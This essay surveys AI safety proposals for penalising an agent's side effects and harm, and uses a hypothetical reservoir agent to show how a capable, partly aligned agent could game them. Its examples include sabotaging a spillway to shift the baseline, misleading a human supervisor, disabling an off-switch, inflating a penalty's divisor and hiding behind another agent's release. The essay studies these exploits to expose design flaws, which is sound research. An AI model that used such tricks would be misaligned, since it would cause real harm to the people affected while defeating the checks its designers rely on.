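# How capable, partly aligned AI agents can exploit penalties for harm

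## What a harm penalty measures and what it depends on

A harm penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to the harm the agent causes, according to some measure. AI safety researchers have studied such penalties since the second half of the 2010s because designers can usually state the task they have in mind but cannot list everything the agent should leave alone. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room should not knock over a vase, but hardly anyone who writes down the goal "box at the far wall" will think of vases. A general penalty for causing harm would cover the vase and the other things nobody thought of.

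A harm penalty requires expressing harm as a number. To do this, someone must decide what counts as a loss, what to compare the agent's conduct with, and whose forecast of events to trust. The result is the *measured harm*, which can differ from the *actual harm*, the loss that people suffer. In simple settings the two agree well enough that lowering one lowers the other. But a capable agent with a wide choice of actions may find some that cause actual harm the measure misses. Since only measured harm enters the agent's score, the score does not discourage those actions.

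### Reward minus weighted harm

Most of this work takes place in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Reward* is a number that the designers attach to states of the world or to actions. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may specify a single action or a probability for each action. *Utility* is a number that describes how good an outcome is for some person, and the agent's reward may or may not track it. When outcomes are uncertain, both the agent and the analyst use the *expected value*, which is the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 is an expected loss of 5.

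With these terms the penalised objective fits on one line:

score = reward − λ × measured harm

The designers choose the weight λ (lambda), which is zero or more, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected score. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that most proposals in the literature share this form. In the paper's version, λ multiplies the distance between the current state and a baseline state, the state that would have come about under some default behaviour. This default behaviour is called the *baseline policy*, and it is often to do nothing.

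Subtracting a penalty from an agent's reward, unlike a ban, allows an irreversible act when the reward for it is large enough. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with two cases. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path to the agent's destination. In the other, the agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible acts would save the vase but also rule out the omelette, however much the omelette was worth. A penalty of the right size outweighs the few seconds the agent gains by walking through the vase, but not the reward for making the omelette.

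Suppose an agent runs a reservoir above a village and earns reward by releasing water. If it does nothing, the village's welfare stays at 100. A slow release earns 20 and harms no one, while a fast release earns 50 and lowers the village's welfare to 70. Without a penalty, the agent chooses the fast release because it earns more. With λ = 2, the slow release scores 20 − 2 × 0 = 20 and the fast release scores 50 − 2 × 30 = −10, so the penalty works as intended and the agent chooses the slow release.

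### Four inputs

The 30 in that sum depends on several choices as well as on facts about the village. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) splits the problem into a baseline, a measure of impact and a world model, and treats the weight as a separate difficulty.

Philosophers have long argued about the baseline. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman notes that on many accounts, you harm someone if you leave them worse off than in a baseline case. He prefers the case in which you had done nothing to them. Suppose Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have enjoyed. If the default is that she gives him nothing, she has not harmed him. But if Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has paid in advance, the natural default is that she hands over the clubs, so the same omission harms him. Richens, Beard and Thompson use these cases in *Counterfactual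 harm* (2022) to argue that the default should follow from what the agent is obliged to do. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern set a default level of utility instead of a default action. For a waiter, they use the customary 20% tip, so a diner who leaves 20% does no harm, even though she could have left more. Even "doing nothing" can mean staying idle from the start or only at the latest step. In the reservoir example, using a baseline of 70 instead of 100 would reduce the measured harm of the fast release to zero without making the village any better off.

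The description of outcomes determines which differences from the baseline count. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste. Some reactions give off harmless gases and others give off poisons. The system has a reason to pick the reaction that yields the most product for the least waste by mass, which may be a toxic one. Changing λ can't fix this, because the description doesn't include toxicity. The village's total welfare is a similarly coarse description. If the upper half of the village gains 15 and the lower half loses 15, the total stays at 100 and the measured harm stays at 0. Adding up losses person by person avoids this mistake, but the obvious method, summing each person's expected harm, can also give counterintuitive answers, according to *Quantifying Harm*.

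A harm penalty also depends on the agent's *world model*, the representation of how the world works that it uses to predict outcomes. When the agent decides, both the 100 and the 70 are forecasts. After a fast release, someone can check the 70 in the village, but nobody can check the 100, because it describes what would have happened if the gates had stayed shut. Naiff and Goel stress that no agent has access to the true dynamics of the world, so the baseline and the deviation from it both come from an imperfect model that the agent itself maintains.

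Designers have little to go by in setting the weight, λ. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) suggest interpreting λ, loosely, as the designers' degree of doubt about the reward function they wrote. Lindner and colleagues describe another interpretation, in which λ is the value at which a penalised agent makes the same choice as it would under a fixed limit on harm. Neither interpretation gives a specific value for λ. In practice, designers tend to start with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. But the useful range may be narrow. In a variant of the example where the slow release also causes the village a loss of 10, the agent prefers the slow release only while λ is between 1.5 and 2. A designer who lowered λ from 2.1 to 1.4 would see the agent switch from doing nothing straight to the fast release.

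### Counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues offer what they describe as the first statistical definition of harm. They begin from the view, widespread in philosophy, that an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance had the agent not performed it, and they replace "not performed it" with a default action that the analyst specifies. For a single action with a single outcome, the *counterfactual harm* is

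harm = E[ max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility) ]

where E stands for the expected value and the utility is that of the affected person, whom they call the user. The average runs over what might have happened under the default, given everything that did happen. Taking the maximum with zero drops every case in which the person came out ahead. Those cases go into a mirror-image quantity, the benefit, which is the expected value of max(0, actual utility − utility under the default action). To judge an action beforehand, the agent averages both quantities over the possible outcomes of that action as well.

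Any difference between two numbers equals its positive part minus its negative part, so averaging gives an identity:

expected utility = expected utility of the default + expected benefit − expected harm

An agent that maximises the user's expected utility is therefore indifferent to harm, in the sense that adding one unit of harm and one unit of benefit leaves its score unchanged. To make the agent averse to harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility. The agent then accepts an extra unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of benefit.

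The paper's leading example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so survival is the same. But half of the people treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while treatment 1 harms nobody. The gain in survival over no treatment equals expected benefit minus expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for treatment 2. Any harm penalty weight λ above zero therefore favours treatment 1, and the authors note that doctors prefer it too.

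Harm aversion in this sense differs from ordinary caution about risk. Alice has put $80 into a risky investment, and an AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a certain $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. It shrinks or cancels the investment instead, because its penalty is the same whether the assistant or the market produced the variance. An assistant that penalises counterfactual harm, with Alice's untouched investment as the default, never reduces her expected return. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one removed 90% of the expected harm and gave up 2% of the effect. This is a strong argument for counting harm separately, at least where the model is sound.

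Two world models may fit every observation and still give different estimates of how much harm an action does. For example, a trial can establish that 80% of patients survive under each treatment, but not how many of those who died would have lived untreated, since nobody observes the same patient both with and without the drug. Richens and colleagues therefore assume that the causal model is known, and note that without it one can obtain only upper bounds on the harm.

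A Russian roulette example in *The Application Matters* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, illustrates this. The post's author and Gelman devised it as an objection to weighting harm more heavily than benefit at all. A player who must use a six-chamber gun with one chamber loaded may switch to a seven-chamber gun, also with one loaded. Switching lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, switching saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills a player who would have lived with probability 5/42. If a life saved counts as +1 and a death caused as −2 (λ = 1), switching scores −4/42, so the harm-averse choice is to keep the six-chamber gun, even though it is more likely to kill the player.

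Koch and co-authors, who defend such utilities, replied that the result can be reasonable elsewhere, since a physician may prefer standard care to a treatment with slightly better odds, and a utility function expresses the decision-maker's preferences. That is fair, but it means that a harm penalty can by design lead to more deaths, even when harm is measured perfectly. The example also assumes that the two guns' outcomes are independent. If every player whom the seven-chamber gun kills would also have died with the six-chamber gun, the death rates stay at 1/6 and 1/7, but the harm of switching falls to zero and the agent switches whatever the value of λ. No number of rounds could show which assumption is correct.

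The definition uses the user's goals in both the reward and the penalty. On paper it uses nobody's beliefs, because it assumes the true causal model, but a working system would use the agent's beliefs. The reservoir agent's case is worse than the harm-averse doctor's because its reward is its own earnings, and the village affects its score only through the penalty. If the penalty fails, no other term protects the village.

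### The Hippocratic principle

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed a limit on harm where the previous proposals put a price on it. Her Hippocratic principle requires that an AI should not, in expectation, make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone. The name recalls the maxim "first, do no harm". Read literally, as the physician Louis Lasagna complained in a remark that *The Application Matters* quotes, the maxim would deny patients every important therapy, since only inert remedies are sure to be harmless. Kosoy's version avoids this by averaging, and by allowing a small tolerance ε (epsilon). For every event T at which one might stop and take stock,

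E over υ [ max(0, V(user alone, υ, T) − V(AI, υ, T)) ] ≤ ε

Here υ (upsilon) ranges over "universes", which are complete hypotheses about the world and the user. V(user alone, υ, T) is the expected value of the situation at T if the user acts unaided in that universe, and V(AI, υ, T) is the expected value if the AI acts. The inequality limits the expected positive shortfall to at most ε.

The baseline policy is the user's own conduct, so an AI that takes over from a competent dam operator has to match the operator and gets no credit for beating an unattended dam. The principle also takes the maximum at a different stage than counterfactual harm does, averaging over good and bad luck within each universe before comparing the result with the baseline. For example, in a universe where treatment 2 has the effects described and the user alone would leave the patient untreated, the treatment raises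 the patient's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.8. The shortfall is zero and the treatment passes, although its counterfactual harm is 0.1. However, gains under one hypothesis cannot make up for losses under another.

The formula uses the user's values but averages over universes with the AI's prior, the probabilities the AI starts from. Kosoy's informal statement refers instead to the user's expectations. An AI whose prior gives almost no weight to the true universe can satisfy the inequality and still do great damage. Kosoy also assumes that the AI has some reliable information about the user's policy and preferences. Her sketch of a system that would meet the requirement uses a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random among the best-scoring fraction of the actions a trusted baseline policy would take.

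### Penalties on impact

The older proposals measure how much the agent changes the world, or how much it changes what it could still do in the world, and use large changes as a proxy for harm. They do not use anyone's utility.

*Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and colleagues, starts from a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of states. Reach(s → x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, lower the more steps it needs to get there from s, and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

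penalty = average over all states x of max(0, Reach(baseline → x) − Reach(current → x))

Breaking a vase incurs a penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state in which that vase is intact, and breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger penalty. A simpler measure, which depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, reaches its maximum after the first irreversible act, so breaking the other ninety-nine vases adds no further penalty.

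*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of type i that the agent could still expect to collect if it takes action a in state s. Writing ∅ for the action of doing nothing,

penalty = sum over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Because the penalty uses the absolute value, it penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately because an agent that evades shutdown becomes better able to pursue nearly any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Before applying λ, they divide the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals when it does nothing. In their test environments, reaching the goal is worth 1 and ends the episode, which removes all remaining options and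 makes the divided penalty exactly 1. After the penalty, the goal is therefore worth 1 − λ, so with λ above 1 the agent never goes there.

Neither formula includes any person's goals. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so a state in which the village is flooded counts as much as one in which it is dry. The auxiliary rewards in AUP may even be random. Turner and colleagues defend this by arguing from everyday experience that the ability to achieve one goal correlates with the ability to achieve others, so an agent that keeps its options open for arbitrary goals will probably keep them open for the right one. This correlation is plausible in a small world with a few objects. But the penalties measure the agent's own options, so a fast release of water counts only to the extent that it changes what the reservoir agent can do afterwards, and a drained basin may count for more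 than a flooded street. The agent also makes the estimates of reachability and attainable reward.

### Paying the penalty and exploiting it

An agent is *partly aligned* if its goals agree with the designers' in many situations but not in all. The reservoir agent is partly aligned because on most days it and the designers both favour a slow release over none, and they disagree only about a fast release. The harm penalty is meant for the cases where they disagree.

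Such an agent may cause harm despite a penalty simply because the harmful action still scores higher. With λ = 0.5, the fast release scores 50 − 15 = 35, which beats 20, and the village loses 30. The same happens at λ = 2 if water becomes three times as valuable, because the fast release then scores 150 − 60 = 90 against 60 for the slow one. Sometimes causing the harm is right, as when breaking eggs to make an omelette. When it is wrong, the fault lies in the weight, and the designers can find it by inspecting the agent's accounts, which still show a harm of 30.

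An *exploit* is a course of action that lowers measured harm without an equal fall in actual harm. Turner and colleagues had this danger in mind when they asked that a penalty give the agent no incentive to "artificially reduce the measured penalty". At λ = 2, the fast release scores higher than the slow one once its measured harm drops below 15, whatever happens to the village. If the agent can reduce that measured harm to zero, the fast release still scores higher as long as the agent gives up less than 30 units of reward to do so. The agent gets the same credit for building a levee that keeps the houses dry as for changing how harm is calculated while the houses flood, so it will choose whichever takes away less reward. A larger λ doesn't help once an exploit has brought measured harm to zero, because the penalty is then zero for any λ.

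## Manipulating the baseline

In the reservoir example, the fast release has a measured harm of 30 because the village would otherwise be at 100. The agent can reduce the measured harm without keeping any more houses dry if it changes what would happen if it did nothing, so that the village would be below 100 anyway. How easily it can do this depends on where the baseline starts.

### Three baselines

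The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the world when the designers switch the agent on. It requires only a record of that moment, not a simulation, and nothing the agent does later can alter it. But the agent is penalized for every change since then, whoever caused it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the dish, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent penalized for irreversible changes has a reason to take the dish off the belt. They call this *interference*. In the reservoir example, a drought that lowered the village's welfare to 90 would add 10 to the agent's measured harm. The baseline can also understate harm. If the village would have grown to 120 without the agent, a release that keeps it at 100 has a measured harm of zero.

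The *initial-inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start, computed by simulating the world with the agent idle at every step. Droughts and hungry customers appear in the simulation too, so the agent isn't penalized for them and has no reason to interfere with them. However, the agent is penalized for as long as the real world differs from the simulated one, even if the designers wanted that difference. This gives it a reason to undo its work after collecting the reward, which is one form of offsetting.

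Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise-inaction baseline* to remove that incentive. It is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at its latest step, given everything it did before. The agent receives a penalty for each effect once, when it causes the effect, and never receives one for doing nothing. Turner and colleagues also wanted to leave room for people's responses to the agent, which become part of the baseline one step later.

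The results of the agent's earlier actions also become part of the baseline, so an agent that plans ahead can choose an early action for its effect on later comparisons. Counterfactual harm has the same weakness when an agent applies it one decision at a time. In Richens and colleagues' definition, the context of a decision is everything the decision cannot influence, and it stays the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. This is reasonable for a single decision, but in a series of decisions, the context of each one includes whatever the agent did before.

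### Disabling the spillway

Suppose the dam has a spillway that carries off excess water during storms and keeps the village's welfare at 100. At the first step, before a storm, the agent disables the spillway. Nobody loses any welfare yet. At the second step, the storm arrives. If the agent now does nothing, water runs over the dam and the village's welfare falls to 60. If it makes a fast release, welfare falls only to 70, and the agent earns its usual 50.

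Under a stepwise baseline that compares only immediate results, the measured harm of disabling the spillway is 100 − 100 = 0. The measured harm of the fast release is max(0, 60 − 70) = 0, and its benefit under the mirror-image formula is 10. The plan scores 50, compared with 20 for a slow release with the spillway intact, even though the village has lost 30.

The detour doesn't change the initial-inaction baseline. The village would be at 100 if the agent had never acted, so the measured harm is 30 and the score is 50 − 60 = −10, the same as for a fast release without tampering.

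A stepwise baseline can also include *inaction rollouts*, simulations of the future in which the agent does nothing further. At the first step, the rollout that starts with the spillway disabled ends at 60, and the one that starts with it working ends at 100. Disabling the spillway then has a measured harm of 40, the fast release adds no further harm, and the plan scores 50 − 80 = −30.

| Baseline | Harm measured at step 1 | Harm measured at step 2 | Score at λ = 2 |
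|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Stepwise inaction, full rollouts | 40 | 0 | −30 |
| Initial inaction (one comparison at the end) | – | 30 | −10 |

To see exactly when the trick works, let B be the village's welfare if the agent does nothing after tampering, and let c be the reward the agent gives up in order to tamper. Without rollouts, the plan scores

50 − c − 2 × max(0, B − 70)

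and it beats the slow release when this exceeds 20. If tampering is free, the agent only has to push B below 85. If B is 70 or less, the agent can give up almost 30 units of reward on the tampering and still come out ahead. A higher λ narrows the range (at λ = 10, B has to be below 73), but once B reaches 70, no λ makes a difference. Two other conditions matter. The tampering must do its damage later than the step at which it happens, and the agent must plan at least two steps ahead. An agent that maximised only its score at the current step would have no reason to touch the spillway.

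The agent can exploit the baseline even if it is honest about its forecasts. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI's expected harm relative to a baseline decision in a given context, and uses the AI's behaviour to derive limits on what it can believe about that harm. An overseer could use these limits to look for agents that knowingly choose harmful decisions. But in a context where the spillway is already disabled, the reservoir agent correctly believes that the fast release leaves the village better off than inaction would.

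### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The gap that the reservoir agent uses also affects agents that don't plan to exploit it. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off the end and breaks a few steps later. The vase is still intact when the agent puts it down, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase too. The agent is therefore never penalized for the break, which is the problem inaction rollouts are meant to correct.

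If the rollouts are complete and accurate, they also rule out the spillway trick. Write Wₖ for the village's final welfare if the agent carries out the first k steps of its plan and then does nothing. In the example, W₀ = 100, W₁ = 60 and W₂ = 70. Stepwise harm with full rollouts is the sum of all the drops in this series, while initial-inaction harm is the overall drop. For a plan of n steps,

sum over k of max(0, Wₖ₋₁ − Wₖ) ≥ max(0, W₀ − Wₙ)

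because the drops must at least cover the distance from W₀ down to Wₙ. The agent can't lower its total below the initial-inaction figure by taking a detour. It can only raise it, as the 40 in the table shows.

The result fails if the rollouts stop too early. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later time step, and Krakovna and colleagues note that this misses any later effect. If the rollouts cover ten steps, an agent that disables the spillway eleven steps before the storm receives no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the futures at every later step and give distant steps less weight. They discount the agent's reward at the same rate, so when a distant loss counts for half as much, the reward that goes with it does too, and the agent gains nothing from the delay by itself.

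A penalty on abilities has a similar problem. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which is worth 1 per step. The penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is only 1, although one would expect 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 250 with the γ of 0.996 used in their tests. The penalty is small because it compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing now, and an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so it seems to lose very little by waiting. Using rollouts in which the agent stays idle restores the large penalty.

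Even with complete rollouts, an agent can be penalized for harm that never happens. If the reservoir agent disables the spillway and repairs it before the storm, nobody loses anything, but the agent is still penalized for a harm of 40. The repair doesn't reduce that penalty, so the agent gains nothing from making it. Krakovna has described the same problem with a car that accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. The collision is then the default outcome, so braking earns no credit. Designers could give credit for rises in W as well as penalizing drops, but the sum then simplifies to W₀ − Wₙ, which is the initial-inaction comparison and brings back the incentive to offset.

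Lindner and colleagues object to the assumption that the agent does nothing after each action. Under that assumption, an agent that jumps can't prepare for its landing, so harmless jumps look dangerous. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead, while keeping inaction for the baseline. Taken literally, this gives the agent a new way to lower its penalty. An agent that waits one step and then makes a fast release is penalized 30 while it waits, because its policy already leads to 70 instead of 100, and another 30 when it acts. An agent that disables the spillway in the first step instead of waiting is penalized 30 only once, because the baseline at the second step has fallen to 60. In this example the slow release still scores highest, but tampering halves the measured harm of the fast one.

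### When doing nothing is dangerous

All these comparisons treat inaction as harmless. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction may be disastrous in a task that needs continuous control. If an agent is driving on a highway, doing nothing will probably cause a crash, and compared with a crash, almost any manoeuvre has a measured harm of zero. The initial-inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

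An agent can create such a situation. Suppose the reservoir agent persuades the village to let it run the gates in place of the staff. The village then floods in every storm unless the agent acts, so the stepwise baseline is 60 whenever a storm comes. If the agent does nothing and the village floods, its measured harm is zero, because the baseline is also inaction.

A commitment can have the same effect as a disabled spillway. The agent might sign a contract on the village's behalf that promises a large delivery of water by Friday, with a forfeit for missing the deadline that would lower the village's welfare to 60. A fast release delivers the water and leaves the village at 70. The numbers are the same as with the spillway, but nobody has broken anything and each step looks like ordinary business. Full rollouts would assign a harm of 40 to the signing, provided the model used for them includes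 the contract's terms.

The initial-inaction baseline prevents this only as long as the start stays fixed. Many agents run in episodes, and if each morning counts as a new start, a contract signed the evening before becomes part of the new baseline. As a compromise, Krakovna suggests restarting the baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward, so that the agent has no reason to undo its successes. An agent could then disable the spillway, collect some small reward and continue with a baseline of 60. Her proposal therefore keeps inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end.

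The meaning of "nothing" also matters. Lindner and colleagues note that early work on low-impact AI by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein used a baseline in which nobody had ever deployed the agent. This can differ from a world in which the agent is present but idle. If the village dismissed its gate staff when it installed the agent, an idle agent leaves the gates unattended, whereas without the agent the staff would still be there. Comparing against the world without the agent is fairer to the village, but it requires forecasting what people would have done in that world.

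Another option is to use a policy that experts know to be safe as the baseline instead of inaction. Lindner and colleagues mention this and add that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. A competent operator who found the spillway disabled would repair it, which would return the baseline to 100 and the measured harm of the fast release to 30. But if the agent has wrecked the spillway beyond repair and a fast release is now the best anyone could do, the baseline is 70 and the measured harm is zero again.

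Lindner and colleagues also describe environments in which small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. Any action there leads far from the baseline, so the agent does nothing unless the designers set λ low, and a low λ gives little protection against serious harm. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of comparing two particular histories. Lindner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet turned this into a working penalty.

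### Acting through people

A baseline must specify how to treat people's reactions to the agent. Suppose the reservoir agent sends its human supervisor a misleading warning that the dam may burst. The supervisor orders a fast release, the agent earns 50 and the village falls to 70. When the agent sends the warning, nothing has happened to the village yet. By the next step, the supervisor has already decided, so the release will go ahead even if the agent does nothing more. A stepwise baseline without rollouts therefore compares 70 with 70 and gives a measured harm of zero.

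With rollouts, the result depends on the simulated supervisor. If the simulated people act as they would have without the agent's message, the measured harm is still zero. Krakovna objects to this choice because an agent that isn't penalized for human reactions has a reason to act through humans. It could persuade, deceive or threaten someone into doing what it would be penalized for doing itself.

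If the simulated supervisor does react to the warning, the measured harm is 30, as it should be. But the agent is also penalized for reactions that people are entitled to have. Suppose it issues an accurate flood forecast and a farmer decides to sell her cattle at a loss. The loss would not have occurred without the forecast, so the agent has a reason to withhold the forecast or to keep people from acting on it. Some researchers have worried that such an agent would try to hold people in stasis. Krakovna is less sure, because holding people in stasis is a very large effect, and the penalty might instead teach the agent to avoid undue influence.

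Ideally the agent would be penalised for the supervisor's decision but not for the farmer's, because it misled only the supervisor. None of the formulas contains a term for misleading someone, and adding one would require a definition of manipulation, which depends on judgements about acceptable influence. It would be hard to avoid such judgements by changing only the baseline.

### Inflating the divisor in AUP

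In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the agent can also change the scale that divides the penalty, which is its total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. Turner and colleagues divide by this scale because the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary. Without the division, doubling all of the rewards would double the penalty even if the situation stayed the same. But the scale depends on the current state, which the agent can change through its actions.

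Suppose the scale is 100 and a harmful action changes the agent's abilities by 30. The penalty is 0.3λ. If the agent first raises the scale to 300, the penalty for the same action falls to 0.1λ. AUP also penalizes gains in ability, so raising the scale in a single action would incur a penalty of 200/100 × λ = 2λ, and the agent would need ten harmful actions to offset it. If the agent raises the scale in many small steps, each gain is divided by a scale that has already grown, and the total penalty approaches λ × ln 3, or about 1.1λ. Six harmful actions are then enough to offset it. The penalty for raising the scale may be lower still if the comparison uses no rollouts because, as the off-switch example shows, gains that the agent could equally well make one step later are barely penalized.

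This calculation assumes that the harmful action changes the agent's abilities by 30 in both states, which may not hold, since a more powerful agent's actions often have larger effects. Turner and colleagues also allow designers to divide by the penalty of some mild action instead. The agent would then benefit from making the mild action less mild, for example by rigging a valve so that one turn floods a field. Designers could impose a penalty large enough to deter any action expected to raise the divisor, but this relies on the agent's own forecasts of which actions would do so. It seems simpler to compute the divisor once, before the agent acts, and keep it fixed, though the penalty would then no longer adapt to the agent's situation.

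### Backup causes

The baseline can be low even if the agent hasn't tampered with it. If someone else would have caused the same loss, the victim is no worse off than under inaction, and counterfactual harm is zero. Philosophers call such cases *preemption*, because one cause acts before another can. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that has to choose whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps. One holds refugees and the other holds rebels who are about to kill them all. The drone bombs the wrong camp, killing the refugees. They would have died anyway, so the counterfactual harm to them is zero.

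Two agents can provide this excuse for each other. Suppose a second agent runs a reservoir on another river above the same village. A fast release from either reservoir floods the same low-lying houses and lowers welfare to 70, and two fast releases do no more damage than one. If only one agent makes a fast release, it scores −10. If both do, welfare would have been 70 without either agent's own release, so each has a measured harm of zero and scores 50. If both make slow releases, each scores 20. An agent that expects the other to make a fast release therefore does best to make one too. Neither has moved its own baseline, and starting the simulation earlier doesn't help if the simulation treats the other agent's conduct as given.

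Beckers and colleagues replace the simple comparison with a definition of *actual causation*. An event is an actual cause of an outcome, relative to some alternative event, if three conditions hold. First, both the event and the outcome happened. Second, swapping the event for the alternative, while holding some other facts at their actual values, changes the outcome. Third, no smaller part of the event would be enough. The second condition deals with backup causes. In their example, from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. The cannonball did not kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

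An event then harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than the outcome of an alternative, and their utility is below a *default utility*. The harm is *strict* if the alternative also would not actually have turned out worse. The default utility lets the definition handle omissions. For example, Alice does not harm Bob by never giving him golf clubs if he has no claim to them, because his utility without them is not below the default. The default is higher for a caddie who has received new clubs at the start of every season, so the same omission would harm the caddie.

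Under this definition, the fast release harmed the village, but not strictly. The release prevented water from running over the dam. If we remove the release but still assume that no water ran over the dam, the village stays at 100, so the release counts as a harm. It is not a strict harm because inaction would actually have led to 60. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse collision. The manufacturer can say that the harm was justified, but Bob can reply that the car should have alerted him. If the model includes this option, the harm is strict. The reservoir agent likewise loses its excuse once the model includes the option of repairing the spillway, so whoever lists the options can influence the verdict.

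Under the definition, the two simultaneous reservoir releases together caused the flood, but neither counts as a cause by itself, because the other release would still have flooded the village. Designers would still have to penalize each agent for its part in the joint cause and decide how to divide the 30 between them.

*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) offers another test for backup causes, in settings that combine discrete actions with continuous change. The test replaces the primary cause of an effect with a no-op and checks whether another action becomes the primary cause. If so, that action was a backup, and the test replaces it too, repeating until no cause remains. Using the resulting world as the baseline for a harm penalty would prevent the agent from avoiding the penalty because a backup would have caused the same harm. But the penalty would also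 apply to losses that the agent's victims could not have escaped.

Richens and colleagues still compare two worlds but let the analyst exclude some causal paths. For example, suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. To find the direct harm, the analyst removes Alice's theft but keeps Eve inactive, as she actually was. Bob still has his clubs in that world, so Alice's theft counts as a harm. Beckers and colleagues object that analysts can get the result they want by choosing which paths to exclude.

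Richens and colleagues answer that no single causal formula could suit every case. A thief who takes one dollar from Bob harms him, even if this stops a better thief from taking two. Someone who shoots Bob to spare him death by torture arguably does not harm him, yet the two cases have the same causal structure. Richens and colleagues also criticise the causal definition for finding harm where there is none. In one example, an officer leaves a drowning soldier in a river, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. A second sharpshooter would have killed him if the officer had attempted a rescue. If we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way.

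At the second step of the spillway example, the agent is in the same position as an honest operator whose spillway was destroyed by lightning. Both make a fast release that leaves the village at 70 instead of 60. The difference is that the agent disabled the spillway itself, so a measure based only on the second step cannot distinguish the agent's sabotage from the operator's rescue.

### Choosing a default utility

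An inaction baseline is a forecast of how well off someone would be if the agent did nothing. A default utility is instead a standard for how well off they should be, so if the village's default is fixed at 100, disabling the spillway does not lower it. This prevents the manipulation that the reservoir agent used, but leaves open who sets the default and how.

Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They see an advantage in letting people who disagree about harm, such as whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by euthanasia, frame their disagreement as one about the default. This may be reasonable in a court, where both sides can argue. But a penalty must have a numerical value before the agent acts, and if that value depends on custom, as it does for the caddie, the agent may be able to change the custom.

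Suppose the default is the village's average welfare over the previous five years, and the agent makes a fast release every year. In the first year, the default is 100, the measured harm is 30 and the agent scores −10. Over the next five years, the default falls to 94, 88, 82, 76 and 70, and the agent's score rises to 2, 14, 26, 38 and 50. Its total after six years is 120, the same as from six slow releases. Every year after that, it scores 30 more than it would from a slow release. The measured harm is then zero, although the village's welfare is still 70. An agent that plans far enough ahead will accept the low scores of the early years. A fixed default prevents this but goes out of date as the village grows or declines for other reasons.

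A fixed default also leaves everything above it unprotected. If a good harvest brings the village to 130 and the default is 100, the agent can take the extra 30 without causing any measured harm. Richens and colleagues give a related example in which a thief empties Bob's account just before a sympathetic colleague refunds him. Bob ends up at his default, so by this definition the theft did not harm him.

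Checking for actual causation is also difficult in practice, because it means searching through combinations of facts to hold fixed, and the work grows quickly with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect the models used in questions of harm to be small. Richens and colleagues reply that even their model of a single drug has a continuous range of doses and effects, which rules out such a search. A learning agent would have to repeat the search for a vast number of possible actions.

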